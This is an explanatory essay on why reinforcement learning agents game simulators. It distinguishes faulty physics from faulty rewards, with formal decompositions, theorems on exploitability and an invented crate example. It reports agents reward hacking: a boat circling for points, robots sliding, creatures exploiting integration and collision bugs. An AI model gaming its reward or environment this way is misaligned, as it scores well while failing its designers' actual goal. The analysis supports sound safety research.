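# Wrong physics or wrong reward: telling apart two reasons why agents game simulators

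## What can be wrong when an agent games a simulator?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical score, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of this training happens in simulators, programs that compute how a game or part of the physical world responds to the agent's actions. Agents sometimes score highly there without doing what their designers wanted. The fault can lie in the score, the simulated world or both, and researchers often use the same few terms for all three cases.

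An agent can exploit a faulty score even when the game works as built, as happened when OpenAI trained one on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course and does not directly reward progress around it. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It scored about 20 percent more than human players on average, without needing to finish the race.

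*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), a post from the AI company DeepMind, describes a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues classify this as a simulator bug. Someone trying to stop the robot from sliding would start with the physics code, rather than the scoring rule they would start with to stop the boat from circling.

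### The parts of a reinforcement learning problem

The usual formal description is the Markov decision process. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write it as a tuple $(S, A, T, I, \mathcal{R}, \gamma)$. For a walking robot the parts are roughly these:

- $S$, the states. A state describes the whole situation at one moment, such as the position and speed of every limb.
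- $A$, the actions, such as the forces that the robot's motors can apply at its joints.
- $T$, the transition function, or dynamics. Given a state and an action, it yields the probability of each possible next state.
- $I$, the probabilities of the different starting states.
- $\mathcal{R}$, the reward, a number for each step. A designer might pay for metres covered.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

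A policy, written $\pi$, is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. Running a policy produces a sequence of states, actions and rewards. The return is the discounted sum of those rewards, and the value of the policy is its average return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. Training searches for policies with a higher $J$. Nothing else in the formula represents what the designer had in mind, and this can matter a lot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, one point at every step forever adds up to 100, while a single prize of 50 for finishing adds up to 50 at most. If an agent has to choose between the two, the better policy is to skip the finish and collect the points.

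In this picture, a simulator supplies the dynamics and the starting states, and the reward is separate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theory paper about agents that optimise against inaccurate models of the world, calls a decision process without its reward an "environment" and a decision process without its dynamics a "task".

In working code, the physics and the reward are harder to separate. The same game program moved the boat and kept the score, and OpenAI used that score as the reward. Even when a designer writes the reward separately, it usually depends on quantities that the simulator computes. For example, a reward for distance uses the robot's position from the physics engine, so a physics error that moves the robot too far increases the reward even if the reward formula is correct. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) makes a related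 point about hardware. Even a reward as abstract as the score in a board game has to be computed by a sensor or a set of transistors, and an agent that can act broadly enough could tamper with them.

### Two differences and three kinds of exploit

The target dynamics are the rules of the world in which designers want the behaviour to work. That may be the physical world, or a game as its makers meant people to play it. The simulated dynamics are the rules the simulator actually computes, and they can differ from the target dynamics. Similarly, the coded reward, which is the score used in training, can differ from the intended reward, which is the score the designers would give if they could judge every outcome correctly. Much of the trouble arises because nobody has written down the intended reward.

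Simulated physics and rewards are both normally approximate. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) notes that physics simulations rarely match the real world exactly, but often run much faster than real time, which makes otherwise infeasible experiments possible. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers substitute a reward they can measure because the true objective may reward an agent too rarely for it to learn, or may be too hard to state precisely.

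Most of these discrepancies do no harm. A discrepancy becomes an exploit when it raises the score of behaviour the designers would reject and the search is good enough to find that behaviour. An exploit can therefore appear when the training algorithm improves, even if the simulator and the reward stay the same. Krakovna and colleagues argue the same about misspecification in general, saying that a strong algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

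A *dynamics exploit* is behaviour that scores well only because the simulated dynamics differ from the target dynamics. A *reward exploit* scores well only because the coded reward differs from the intended reward. A *mixed exploit* needs both differences to score well. We can tell them apart by imagining each difference corrected on its own and asking whether the behaviour would still score well.

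| | Correct only the dynamics | Correct only the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamics exploit | Score collapses | Score stays high |
| Reward exploit | Score stays high | Score collapses |
| Mixed exploit | Score collapses | Score collapses |

The boat belongs in the middle row because there is no physics error to correct, and a score that tracked progress in the race would not reward circling. A mixed exploit could arise if a designer rewarded a walker for the speed of its feet, thinking that fast feet mean fast walking, and an error in the contact physics let the feet vibrate at impossible speeds while the body stayed in place. Correcting the physics would stop the feet from moving that fast, and the vibration would earn nothing if the reward were for ground covered.

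The sliding robot fits the top row only if its designer wanted it to cover ground, however it moved. The intended reward would then score the slide as highly as the coded reward did, and only the physics would be wrong. If the designer specifically wanted the robot to walk, the intended reward would give the slide a low score even inside the faulty simulator. Correcting the reward alone would then remove the behaviour too, and the case starts to look like a mix of wrong physics and wrong reward. The classification therefore depends partly on what we count as part of the intended reward. Designers who train in simulation to get behaviour that works elsewhere have usually left the manner of moving to the physics, assuming that real bodies cannot do absurd things. For them, it seems more natural to read the intended reward as being about ground covered.

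### How researchers have drawn the line

Amodei and colleagues classify accidents by where the design process went wrong, and they put reward hacking under wrong objective functions. But their examples of reward hacking also include software bugs. They imagine an agent that finds a buffer overflow, a memory error, in its own reward function, and they mention real agents that use glitches to win video games. They write that from the agent's point of view, a bug is "simply how the environment works". This is right about the agent, because the training signal doesn't distinguish intended features from mistakes. But designers need to make that distinction to decide what to repair.

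Their scheme also includes a heading for systems with the correct objective that meet conditions unlike those in training, and some simulator faults might have gone there instead. A policy that depends on a physics error and fails on a real robot fits that description fairly well.

Lehman and colleagues drew the line more explicitly. Their field is digital evolution, in which a program copies and varies candidate solutions and keeps the ones that do best on a "fitness function". Fitness plays the part of the coded reward. For a legged robot it might be the distance walked before a fall. From 90 submissions they selected 32 anecdotes, which they say "roughly clustered" into four categories, and two of the four concern faults. In "misspecified fitness functions", what the experimenter asked for differs from what the experimenter thought the request was. In "unintended debugging", evolution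 exposes and exploits bugs in software or hardware that nobody knew about. (The remaining categories hold results that surpassed expectations and results that resemble solutions found in nature.)

Lehman and colleagues describe different mechanisms for wrong rewards and wrong physics. A fitness function is a simple measure standing in for a quality the experimenter cares about, and satisfying the measure through a loophole is often easier than achieving the quality. In a simulator, the search amplifies edge cases and small flaws in the implemented physics until the winning solutions depend on them. Lehman and colleagues see a benefit in this second mechanism, because it exposes errors that would otherwise have stayed in the code. They also judge that misspecified fitness is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises its practitioners. This is a guess based on experience. They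 chose the anecdotes as a "greatest hits" collection, so the number in each category doesn't measure how common each fault is.

Two years later the DeepMind post put the two faults back under one heading. Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. They use "task specification" broadly, to cover the choice of training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the design of the main reward. In this sense, a robot that exploits bad physics has gamed its specification just as much as the boat has, and they call the underlying problem a "failure of abstraction". The post still separates the two faults in its closing list of open challenges, which has one entry for capturing a human idea of the task in a reward function and another for avoiding mistaken assumptions about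 the domain.

*AI Finds A Way* brings these two lines of work together. Lehman, Clune and Krakovna are among its authors, who present it as a sequel to the 2018 collection, with 26 anecdotes from across machine learning. Dharna and colleagues treat reward hacking and specification gaming as two names for one thing, which they divide into two kinds. In the first, the reward signal is flawed, and the agent maximises it through behaviour that is valid under the scoring rules but misses the goal. In the second, the learning environment is too loosely constrained, and the agent gets around the challenge through glitches, omissions or unintended interactions, even though the reward logic may be reasonable. The division helps in choosing a repair, since a flawed reward generally calls for a new reward, while a weak environment usually calls for bug fixes or for constraints that the designers had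 left implicit.

They call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy" because rewards and environmental constraints specify a task jointly. This is fair, but some of the fuzziness comes from how they sort cases. They place one case among the environmental weaknesses because the researchers changed the environment, and write that it would have counted as hacking the reward if the researchers had added a penalty instead. This sorts cases by the repair somebody happened to choose rather than by what let the behaviour earn reward. The maker of the sliding robot could have left the physics alone and added a penalty for whenever the legs locked together. That would have stopped the slide, but the physics would still have been what made sliding earn reward before the repair. The table above sorts cases by cause, so a different repair does not move a case to another row.

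Their environmental category is also wider than "dynamics exploit" because it includes omissions. A simulator can compute everything correctly and still lack a rule that its designers never thought to state. Whether that counts as a difference from the target dynamics depends on whether the rule was part of the world the designers had in mind.

### Narrow and broad senses

"Specification gaming" therefore has a broad sense, used in the 2020 post, that covers both wrong rewards and wrong simulators, and a narrow sense that covers only wrong rewards. DeepMind has used both. In another DeepMind post, *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe specification gaming as systems "exploiting a poor choice of what they are rewarded for". They used the narrow sense because they wanted to contrast failures caused by a bad reward with goal misgeneralisation,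 in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal there. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) still uses the narrow sense, describing specification gaming as exploiting a literal reward specification.

The meaning of "reward hacking" varies even more. Its narrowest sense is the formal one from Skalse and colleagues, who compare the proxy reward that the agent optimises with a reward for the true objective. They call the pair hackable if the two rewards rank some two policies in opposite orders. Both rankings use the same environment dynamics, so the definition cannot directly express a mismatch between a simulator and the world. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* covers that mismatch by defining "model exploitation" as a case where the reward stays fixed and two policies rank in opposite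 orders under two sets of dynamics. In most other writing, "model exploitation" refers to a dynamics exploit against a learned model, which is a neural network that predicts what happens next.

Recent surveys and handbooks also disagree about what counts as reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes "environment-level" exploits as a class of reward hacking, but it uses "environment" to mean the tools, logs, tests and observation channels around a model, not simulated physics. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats specification gaming as the general failure and uses "reward hacking" for exploitation of the reward signal or the evaluation mechanism. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a debugging table for practitioners that lists "reward hacking" and "simulator bug" in separate rows with separate checks. The table gives a policy that discovers impossible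 behaviour as the telltale sign of a simulator bug.

The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous about timing. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some people reserve it for exploits during training, while others apply it to any exploitation of an evaluation function, including after training. The forum post *confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that exploiting a flawed training reward and cheating on a task given in a prompt are different phenomena that need different interventions. These distinctions concern when the exploit happens and what the score is for, which is a separate question from whether the reward or the simulator was wrong.

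These differences in usage change what a claim means. DeepMind's post mentions a collection of around 60 examples of specification gaming. In the narrow sense, these would be about 60 badly chosen rewards, and so evidence of how hard rewards are to write. But the post uses the broad sense, so an unstated share of them may be faults in simulators, which a more careful choice of reward would not have fixed. Similarly, the claim that a better specification would have prevented some behaviour is close to true by definition if the specification includes the simulator. If the specification means only the reward, the claim could be false for the sliding robot even though it is true for the boat.

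## Can the two faults be separated mathematically?

We can also quantify the test of correcting one difference at a time, because the dynamics and the reward appear in different places in the formula for a policy's value.

Suppose a policy $\pi$ runs under dynamics $T$. For each state $s$ and action $a$, count how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted by $\gamma$. Skalse and colleagues call these numbers visit counts, written here as $F_T^{\pi}(s,a)$. To get the policy's value, multiply each visit count by the reward for that state and action, and add up the results:

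$$J_{T,R}(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} F_T^{\pi}(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

The dynamics determine where the policy goes, and the reward determines what it earns there.

This works cleanly only if the reward depends on just the state and the action. A reward for distance covered also depends on the next state. Skalse and colleagues handle such rewards by averaging over the next states that the dynamics produce. This causes no problem in their work because they never change the dynamics, but if the dynamics change, so does the averaged reward. A designer who wants to compare two simulators can avoid this change by storing the robot's previous position in the state.

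### A robot, a crate and four policies

Here is an invented example. A robot must deliver a crate to a spot just behind a wall. The designers want the crate on the spot, but the coded reward comes from a pressure sensor beside it. The simulator also has a bug that lets crates enter walls. The robot can follow one of four policies:

- Carry: take the crate around the wall and put it down on the spot.
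- Clip: push the crate straight through the wall, which is quicker. In the real world the crate just stops at the wall.
- Press: leave the crate behind and press the sensor.
- Wedge: jam the crate inside the wall so that one corner touches the sensor.

| Policy | Simulated dynamics, coded reward | Target dynamics, coded reward | Simulated dynamics, intended reward | Target dynamics, intended reward |
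|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Clip | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Press | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Wedge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training uses the first column, so a good enough algorithm finds the wedge. If the designers repair only the reward, training uses the third column and clipping becomes the best policy. If they repair only the physics, training uses the second column and the robot learns to press the sensor. Carrying is the best policy only if they repair both.

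Either repair alone removes the wedge, so a team watching only for the wedge could make one repair, see the behaviour disappear, and conclude that it had found the cause. A second team could make the other repair and conclude the opposite with equally good evidence.

### Splitting the overestimate

Write $\hat{T}$ for the simulated dynamics and $\hat{R}$ for the coded reward, and keep $T$ and $R$ for the target dynamics and the intended reward. The overestimate is the score in training minus the value the designers really get. It splits exactly into three parts:

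$$J_{\hat T,\hat R} - J_{T,R} = \underbrace{(J_{\hat T,R} - J_{T,R})}_{\text{dynamics}} + \underbrace{(J_{T,\hat R} - J_{T,R})}_{\text{reward}} + \underbrace{(J_{\hat T,\hat R} - J_{\hat T,R} - J_{T,\hat R} + J_{T,R})}_{\text{interaction}}$$

The dynamics part is the error that wrong physics would cause with the right reward, and the reward part is the error that a wrong reward would cause with the right physics. The interaction is the remaining error.

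| Policy | Overestimate | Dynamics part | Reward part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clip | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Press | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Wedge | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For clipping and pressing, the split gives the answer we would expect. For the wedge, it puts nothing under either fault. The visit counts help to explain why. In those terms the interaction is

$$\sum_{s,a}\left(F_{\hat T}^{\pi}(s,a) - F_T^{\pi}(s,a)\right)\left(\hat R(s,a) - R(s,a)\right)$$

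so a state adds to it only if the simulator gets the number of visits wrong and the coded reward also misprices the state. A crate inside a wall with its corner on the sensor meets both conditions. The real robot never reaches that state, and the designers would pay nothing for it.

The blame for the wedge's score therefore depends on which fault the designers fix first. If they fix the physics first, the score falls from 10 to 0 and fixing the reward afterwards changes nothing, so this method attributes all 10 points to the physics. It attributes them to the reward instead if the designers fix that first.

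Economists meet this problem when they divide a wage gap between two groups into causes. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, compares methods that change one factor at a time with a method that reports the interaction separately. The one-at-a-time methods include the interaction in one factor's effect without identifying it. Naszodi's example is instant coffee, which needs both powder and water. A one-at-a-time method attributes the pleasure of drinking it to whichever ingredient was added last. With the wedge, the first repair gets the credit, because each repair removes an ingredient instead of adding one. The choice of method can also matter in real data. In Naszodi's figures for Romania between 1977 and 1992, the estimated effect of changing marriage preferences switches from negative to positive if it includes the interaction.

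One possible compromise is to average over the two orders, which for two faults gives the Shapley value, a standard rule for sharing credit. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) works this out for economic decompositions and objects that the average hides distinctions a researcher may care about. The same objection applies here. For the wedge, the average attributes 5 points each to physics and reward. It gives the same split for a policy with values 10, 5, 5 and 0, where the two faults add up independently and each repair removes half the score. A designer would want to tell these cases apart, because one repair is enough to stop the wedge but only halves the other policy's score.

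The interaction can also be negative. Suppose the robot throws the crate over the wall. In the simulator crates never break, so it arrives intact and earns 8 under either reward. In the real world it shatters, but the wreckage still sets off the sensor, so the coded reward is 8 and the intended reward is 0. The dynamics part is 8, the reward part is 8 and the interaction is −8. Either fault alone gives throwing a score of 8, so repairing only one leaves the score unchanged. This is the reverse of a mixed exploit, and someone testing one repair at a time could wrongly conclude that neither the physics nor the reward is at fault.

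Theorists often leave out a separate interaction term because they want to bound the total error, not attribute it to each fault. Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, bounds the error in a policy's value using a reward term and a dynamics term. The proof measures reward error only in states that the policy reaches in the real environment, so the interaction ends up in the dynamics term. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give a bound with the same feature. Both bounds would attribute the wedge entirely to bad physics. They are still valid, but the sizes of their terms don't show how much of the error each fault causes.

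### Two matching definitions

The formal definitions of reward hacking and model exploitation compare how policies rank instead of how far their scores are off. For Skalse and colleagues, two rewards $R$ and $\hat R$ are hackable, relative to a set of policies and a fixed environment with dynamics $T$, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{T,R}(\pi) > J_{T,R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T,\hat R}(\pi') > J_{T,\hat R}(\pi)$$

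In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values all three equally. If the robot earns reward only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more coded reward than cleaning the other two rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. If the robot earns reward for the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable even though the coded reward still omits the kitchen, so an incomplete reward can be safe in this sense.

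In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, two sets of dynamics $T$ and $\hat T$ are exploitable, relative to a set of policies and a fixed task with reward $R$, if the set contains policies such that

$$J_{T,R}(\pi) > J_{T,R}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T,R}(\pi') > J_{\hat T,R}(\pi)$$

In the crate example, changing the reward under the target dynamics reverses the ranking of pressing and carrying, so the two rewards are hackable. Changing the dynamics under the intended reward reverses the ranking of clipping and carrying, so the two sets of dynamics are exploitable.

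Now suppose the robot can only carry or wedge. Under the target dynamics, both rewards give carrying a score of 6 and wedging a score of 0, so the rewards are unhackable. Under the intended reward, both sets of dynamics give the same scores, so the dynamics are unexploitable. The robot still learns to wedge, because wedging scores 10 when training combines the wrong dynamics with the wrong reward. Checking each part against a correct version of the other can therefore miss a mixed exploit. We can detect the wedge with these definitions if we hold the wrong part fixed instead, for example by comparing the two rewards inside the faulty simulator. But the result then depends on which part we hold fixed, much as the blame depended on the order of repair.

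### Can we recast one fault as the other?

The two definitions look very similar, and some results about one carry over to the other. Dann and colleagues treat both problems as "proxy hacking" and extend their analysis from simulators to reward models by substituting terms. This works for their goal of keeping the largest gap between true and predicted value small, whatever causes the gap. It works less well for rankings, because value depends on rewards and on dynamics in different ways.

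A policy's value is linear in the reward but not in the transition probabilities. If we average two reward functions, every policy's value is the average of its values under the two. Averaging two sets of transition probabilities does not generally have this effect. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it stands, falls over with probability $p$ after each step, and earns nothing once it has fallen. Its value is $1/(1-\gamma(1-p))$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 10 if $p = 0$ and 1 if $p = 1$. At $p = 0.5$, halfway between these cases, the value is about 1.8, while the average of the two values is 5.5. The relationship is nonlinear because the chance of still standing after ten steps is the product of ten transition probabilities, whereas the reward at each step enters the sum only once.

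Dynamics are also more constrained than rewards. Transition probabilities cannot be negative and must sum to 1. A reward function can contain any finite numbers, and reversing its sign gives another reward function. Skalse and colleagues rely on this freedom in their proofs, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* needed a different method for dynamics.

The paper does prove a link in one direction. Its Proposition 3 says that if two sets of dynamics are exploitable under a reward $R$, then there is some other reward $R'$ that forms a hackable pair with $R$ in an environment with the first set of dynamics. The proof constructs $R'$ directly. In the crate example, take the target dynamics as the first set, the intended reward as $R$, and carrying and clipping as the policies that swap places. The new reward is the difference between their visit counts:

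$$R'(s,a) = F_T^{\text{clip}}(s,a) - F_T^{\text{carry}}(s,a)$$

Under this reward, clipping scores higher than carrying by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive because the two policies behave differently. Carrying scores higher under the intended reward, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders.

This does not show that wrong physics is really a kind of wrong reward. In the real world the clipping policy pushes a crate against a wall, so $R'$ rewards pushing a crate against a wall and penalizes walking around the wall. No designer intended that reward or wrote it by mistake. The formula also doesn't include the faulty simulator, which was used only to pick out the two policies. The intended reward with its sign reversed would satisfy the proposition just as well, since it also assigns clipping a higher return than carrying in the real world. Any reward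 that distinguishes between policies conflicts with its own negative, so we learn very little about the physics from the existence of a conflicting reward.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticises formal definitions of reward hacking on related grounds. It argues that a good definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards that are clearly unrelated to the true objective. The definition from Skalse and colleagues accepts any pair of rewards, and Proposition 3 uses this fact.

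The construction is more interesting if we start from the simulated dynamics. The new reward then reinforces what the carrying robot does in the simulator and penalizes what the clipping robot does there. This is a crude version of what designers do in practice when they add reward terms to compensate for wrong dynamics. However, the new reward guarantees the right order only for two policies that the designers already know about, and the physics is still wrong.

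The converse of Proposition 3 fails. In the paper's Counterexample 1, one reward gives 1 each time the agent takes a particular action, and the other gives 1 each time it takes a different action. One policy always takes the first action and another always takes the second. The rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so the pair of rewards is hackable. But no change to the dynamics could reverse the ranking under either reward, because neither reward depends on what the actions do. For example, if a robot earns points for pressing the left button but its designers wanted it to press the right one, no physics error would explain its behaviour.

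### Nearly every imperfection permits a reversal

Both definitions depend on whether any pair of policies changes order, and in most sets of policies some pair does. The main theorem of *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* considers two ways of assigning values to policies, assuming that neither gives every policy the same value and that they don't rank all the policies identically. If the set of policies contains an open set, meaning a policy together with every small variation in its action probabilities, then some pair must change order.

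The proof uses small changes to a policy. For each way of assigning values, some direction of change raises the value fastest. If the two directions differ anywhere in the open set, some small change raises one value and lowers the other, so the policies before and after that change form a reversed pair. If the directions agree throughout the open set, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities. This contradicts the theorem's assumption that they don't.

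Skalse and colleagues had already used linearity to prove the version for rewards. The new theorem also covers changes in dynamics. Because it is stated for value functions in general, we can use it to compare the coded reward in a faulty simulator with the intended reward in the real world. It therefore covers mixed exploits, which fall outside both definitions, but we cannot use it to determine which fault to repair.

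The result still holds for the set of all policies whose value is within some small distance of the best, and for the set of all policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. With a finite list of policies, rewards have a general guarantee that dynamics lack. Skalse and colleagues proved that any reward then has an unhackable partner that is neither constant nor equivalent to it, and the later paper adds a minor condition that their proof needed. The counterexample for dynamics is harmless, because its three policies keep the same order under all possible dynamics. It shows that an interesting safe pair does not always exist, but not that exploitation is unavoidable on finite lists.

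The theorem does not establish how large a reversal is or whether training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking", and the same is true of exploitability. Experiments are needed to measure how much agents actually exploit learned models.

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

It is more useful to ask whether a reversal can be large. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls two sets of dynamics $\varepsilon$-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one policy is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under the first set and the other is better by more than $\varepsilon$ under the second. Whether this can happen depends on how accurate the simulator is and how far ahead the agent plans.

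The paper measures inaccuracy by total variation distance, written $\delta$. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets of dynamics give to any event at the next step, taken at the worst state and action. It measures planning by the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly how many future steps matter. With rewards between 0 and 1, no reversal larger than $\varepsilon$ is possible if the effective horizon is at most

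$$H(\varepsilon,\delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

For an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of 1, which is the most the agent can earn in one step, this gives

$$H(1,\,0.01) = \frac{2 + \sqrt{0 + 400}}{2} = 11$$

So the safe horizon is 11 steps. At this tolerance the formula simplifies to $1 + 1/\sqrt{\delta}$, and cutting the error by a factor of 100 extends the horizon only to 101 steps. A common discount factor of 0.99 gives an effective horizon of 100 steps, so it would require a simulator with about 100 times less error.

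The proof rests on a result by Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, who worked out exactly how far a policy's value can shift when the dynamics and the reward are slightly wrong. If only the dynamics are wrong and the effective horizon is $h$, the largest possible shift is

$$h - \frac{h}{1 + (h-1)\delta}$$

With $h = 11$ and $\delta = 0.01$, this bound is $11 - 11/1.1 = 1$. A reversal larger than 1 would require the values of the two policies to shift by more than 2 in total, so at least one would have to shift by more than 1, which the bound rules out.

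Lobel and Parr's bound also shows why small errors in dynamics can do more damage than small errors in reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. If the reward is wrong by at most 0.01 per step, a policy's value can be off by at most 1. If the dynamics are wrong by a total variation distance of 0.01, it can be off by almost 50. A wrong reward costs a little at each step, but a wrong transition can send the agent somewhere it never gets back from, and then every later reward is lost. (The two errors are in different units, one a number of points and the other a probability, so this compares how they grow over time and doesn't prove that physics bugs are worse in general.)

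The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, and actual reversals can be much smaller than the bound allows. The paper tests it on pairs of dynamics with three states and an effective horizon of 10. In one pair, the error was 0.81 and the largest reversal was 0.66, against a bound of 8.79. In another, the error was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The overall size of an error is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent can profit from it.

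A bigger problem for physics simulators is that total variation distance ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the simulator and the real world are both deterministic, and the simulator puts a crate one millimetre from where it should be, the two outcomes have no overlap and the distance is 1, the maximum. The wall bug alone would therefore give the crate simulator a score of 1, and its safe horizon at a tolerance of 1 would be 2 steps. For continuous problems, Dann and colleagues recommend measures that take distance into account, such as the Wasserstein distance, which roughly measures how far one would have to move one set of predictions to turn it into the other. The millimetre error is small by that measure, but an agent may still be able to exploit it if it happens at an edge or a point of contact, where a millimetre determines what happens next.

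### States that have no right reward

All these calculations assume that the intended reward has a value in every state the simulator can produce. Talvitie describes a case where this assumption is false.

Shooter is a video game in which a ship at the bottom of the screen fires at three targets near the top. Each shot subtracts 1 point. A hit adds 10 points, or 20 if it strikes the bullseye, and the explosion shows which kind of hit occurred. Talvitie had an agent learn a model that predicts each pixel of the next image from a small patch of pixels around it. When the patch was too small to include the bullet below a target, the model could not predict the explosion correctly and generated images that never appear in the real game.

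Data from the real game cannot determine what reward such an image should get, because the image never occurs there. A reward function could give it any value and still be correct in every state of the real game. Talvitie suggests that 20 would be best for planning if the garbled image stands for a bullseye, but knowing what it stands for requires knowing how this particular model goes wrong. If the model had a different flaw, the same image could stand for a miss.

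Talvitie then tested this by having the agent plan with the flawed model. One of the reward functions followed the rules of the game exactly, checking for the correct explosions and subtracting a point for each shot. Planning with this function failed, even when Talvitie used a training method designed to keep the model's predictions stable over many steps. The model rarely drew a correct explosion, so shooting rarely appeared worthwhile. Talvitie also trained a reward function on the model's own faulty images, pairing each one with the reward that the real game gave at the same moment. With this function and the more stable training method, the agent did about as well as it would have with a perfect model.

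The crate example has the same difficulty in its third column, which applies the intended reward inside the faulty simulator. Clipping scored 9 there because we assumed that the designers care only about where the crate ends up. They might instead say that a crate that has passed through a wall has not been delivered. Clipping's values would then be 9, 0, 0 and 0, the interaction would account for its whole overestimate, and we would classify it as a mixed exploit instead of a dynamics exploit, even though the robot and the simulator were the same. The designers may never have had a reason to decide what such a delivery is worth.

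## How do agents profit from wrong physics when the reward is right?

Even when a reward for distance covered or time survived is exactly what the designers want, an agent can exploit physics errors that make either too easy to achieve. In hand-written simulators, these errors tend to occur where the program approximates something continuous. A simulator advances time in small steps, and it often detects a collision only after two objects overlap. Both shortcuts can create energy out of nothing, and a search for speed favours the bodies and movements that create the most.

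### Energy from the time step

In 1994 Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, with small neural networks driving their joints. The swimmers' fitness depended on their speed through simulated water. Lehman and colleagues recount that some creatures reached unrealistic speeds by rapidly twitching small body parts. The simulator used Euler's method, which worked well for ordinary movement but accumulated errors when parts moved quickly.

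Euler's method treats velocity and acceleration as constant within each time step. A weight on a spring shows what goes wrong. Let $x$ be its distance from rest, $v$ its velocity, $\omega$ the rate at which it oscillates (in radians per second) and $\Delta$ the length of a step. The method computes

$$x' = x + v\Delta, \qquad v' = v - \omega^2 x\Delta$$

For a weight of mass 1 the energy is $E = \tfrac{1}{2}(v^2 + \omega^2x^2)$. If we put in the new values, the cross terms cancel and leave

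$$E' = (1 + \omega^2\Delta^2)\,E$$

A real spring without friction would keep its energy constant. The simulated one gains a little at every step, and the gain grows with the square of the rate of oscillation. With steps of a thousandth of a second, a weight that oscillates once a second gains about 4 percent in that second. One that oscillates ten times a second has about 51 times its starting energy after that second. Sims's creatures were more complicated, since they drove their own joints and pushed against a fluid, but they too gained extra energy by moving small parts fast.

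The published version of Sims's system uses a Runge–Kutta–Fehlberg method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the time step to match. Fitness still depended on swimming speed. According to Lehman and colleagues, once the exploits were gone, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that did not break the laws of physics. Nobody seems to have tried keeping Euler's method and changing the fitness measure instead, but it is hard to see what measure would have been better, since Sims wanted fast swimmers and the twitching creatures were fast inside the simulator.

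### Energy from collisions

The collision code also had a bug. Sims measured jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part above the ground. Some creatures triggered the bug by knocking the corners of two of their own body parts together in a particular way, which threw them into the air. Sims's web page *Evolved Virtual Creatures* has a video of outtakes in which creatures found unexpected ways to cheat.

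Collisions cause trouble partly because simulators allow some overlap between bodies. Sims designed his simulator to let connected parts overlap near their joint so that limbs could swing freely. Similar overlap may have helped the walking robot in DeepMind's 2020 post, which hooked its legs together and slid, though the post doesn't explain what moved it forward.

A better-documented case involves the floor. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes, some passive and some that swell and shrink like muscle. Fitness was how far the robot's centre of mass moved over ten cycles of muscle action. Each condition had 35 runs of 1,000 generations, with 30 robots per generation, so the search could try about a million robots in each condition.

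The simulator set its time step according to the size of the body to save computation. Lehman and colleagues explain that it treated creatures with many cells as less stable and used shorter steps for them, leaving long steps for creatures with few cells. The population evolved towards bodies of only a few cells. During the long steps, the lowest cells sank into the floor before the simulator detected contact, and the physics engine then pushed them back up. These pushes made the creatures vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

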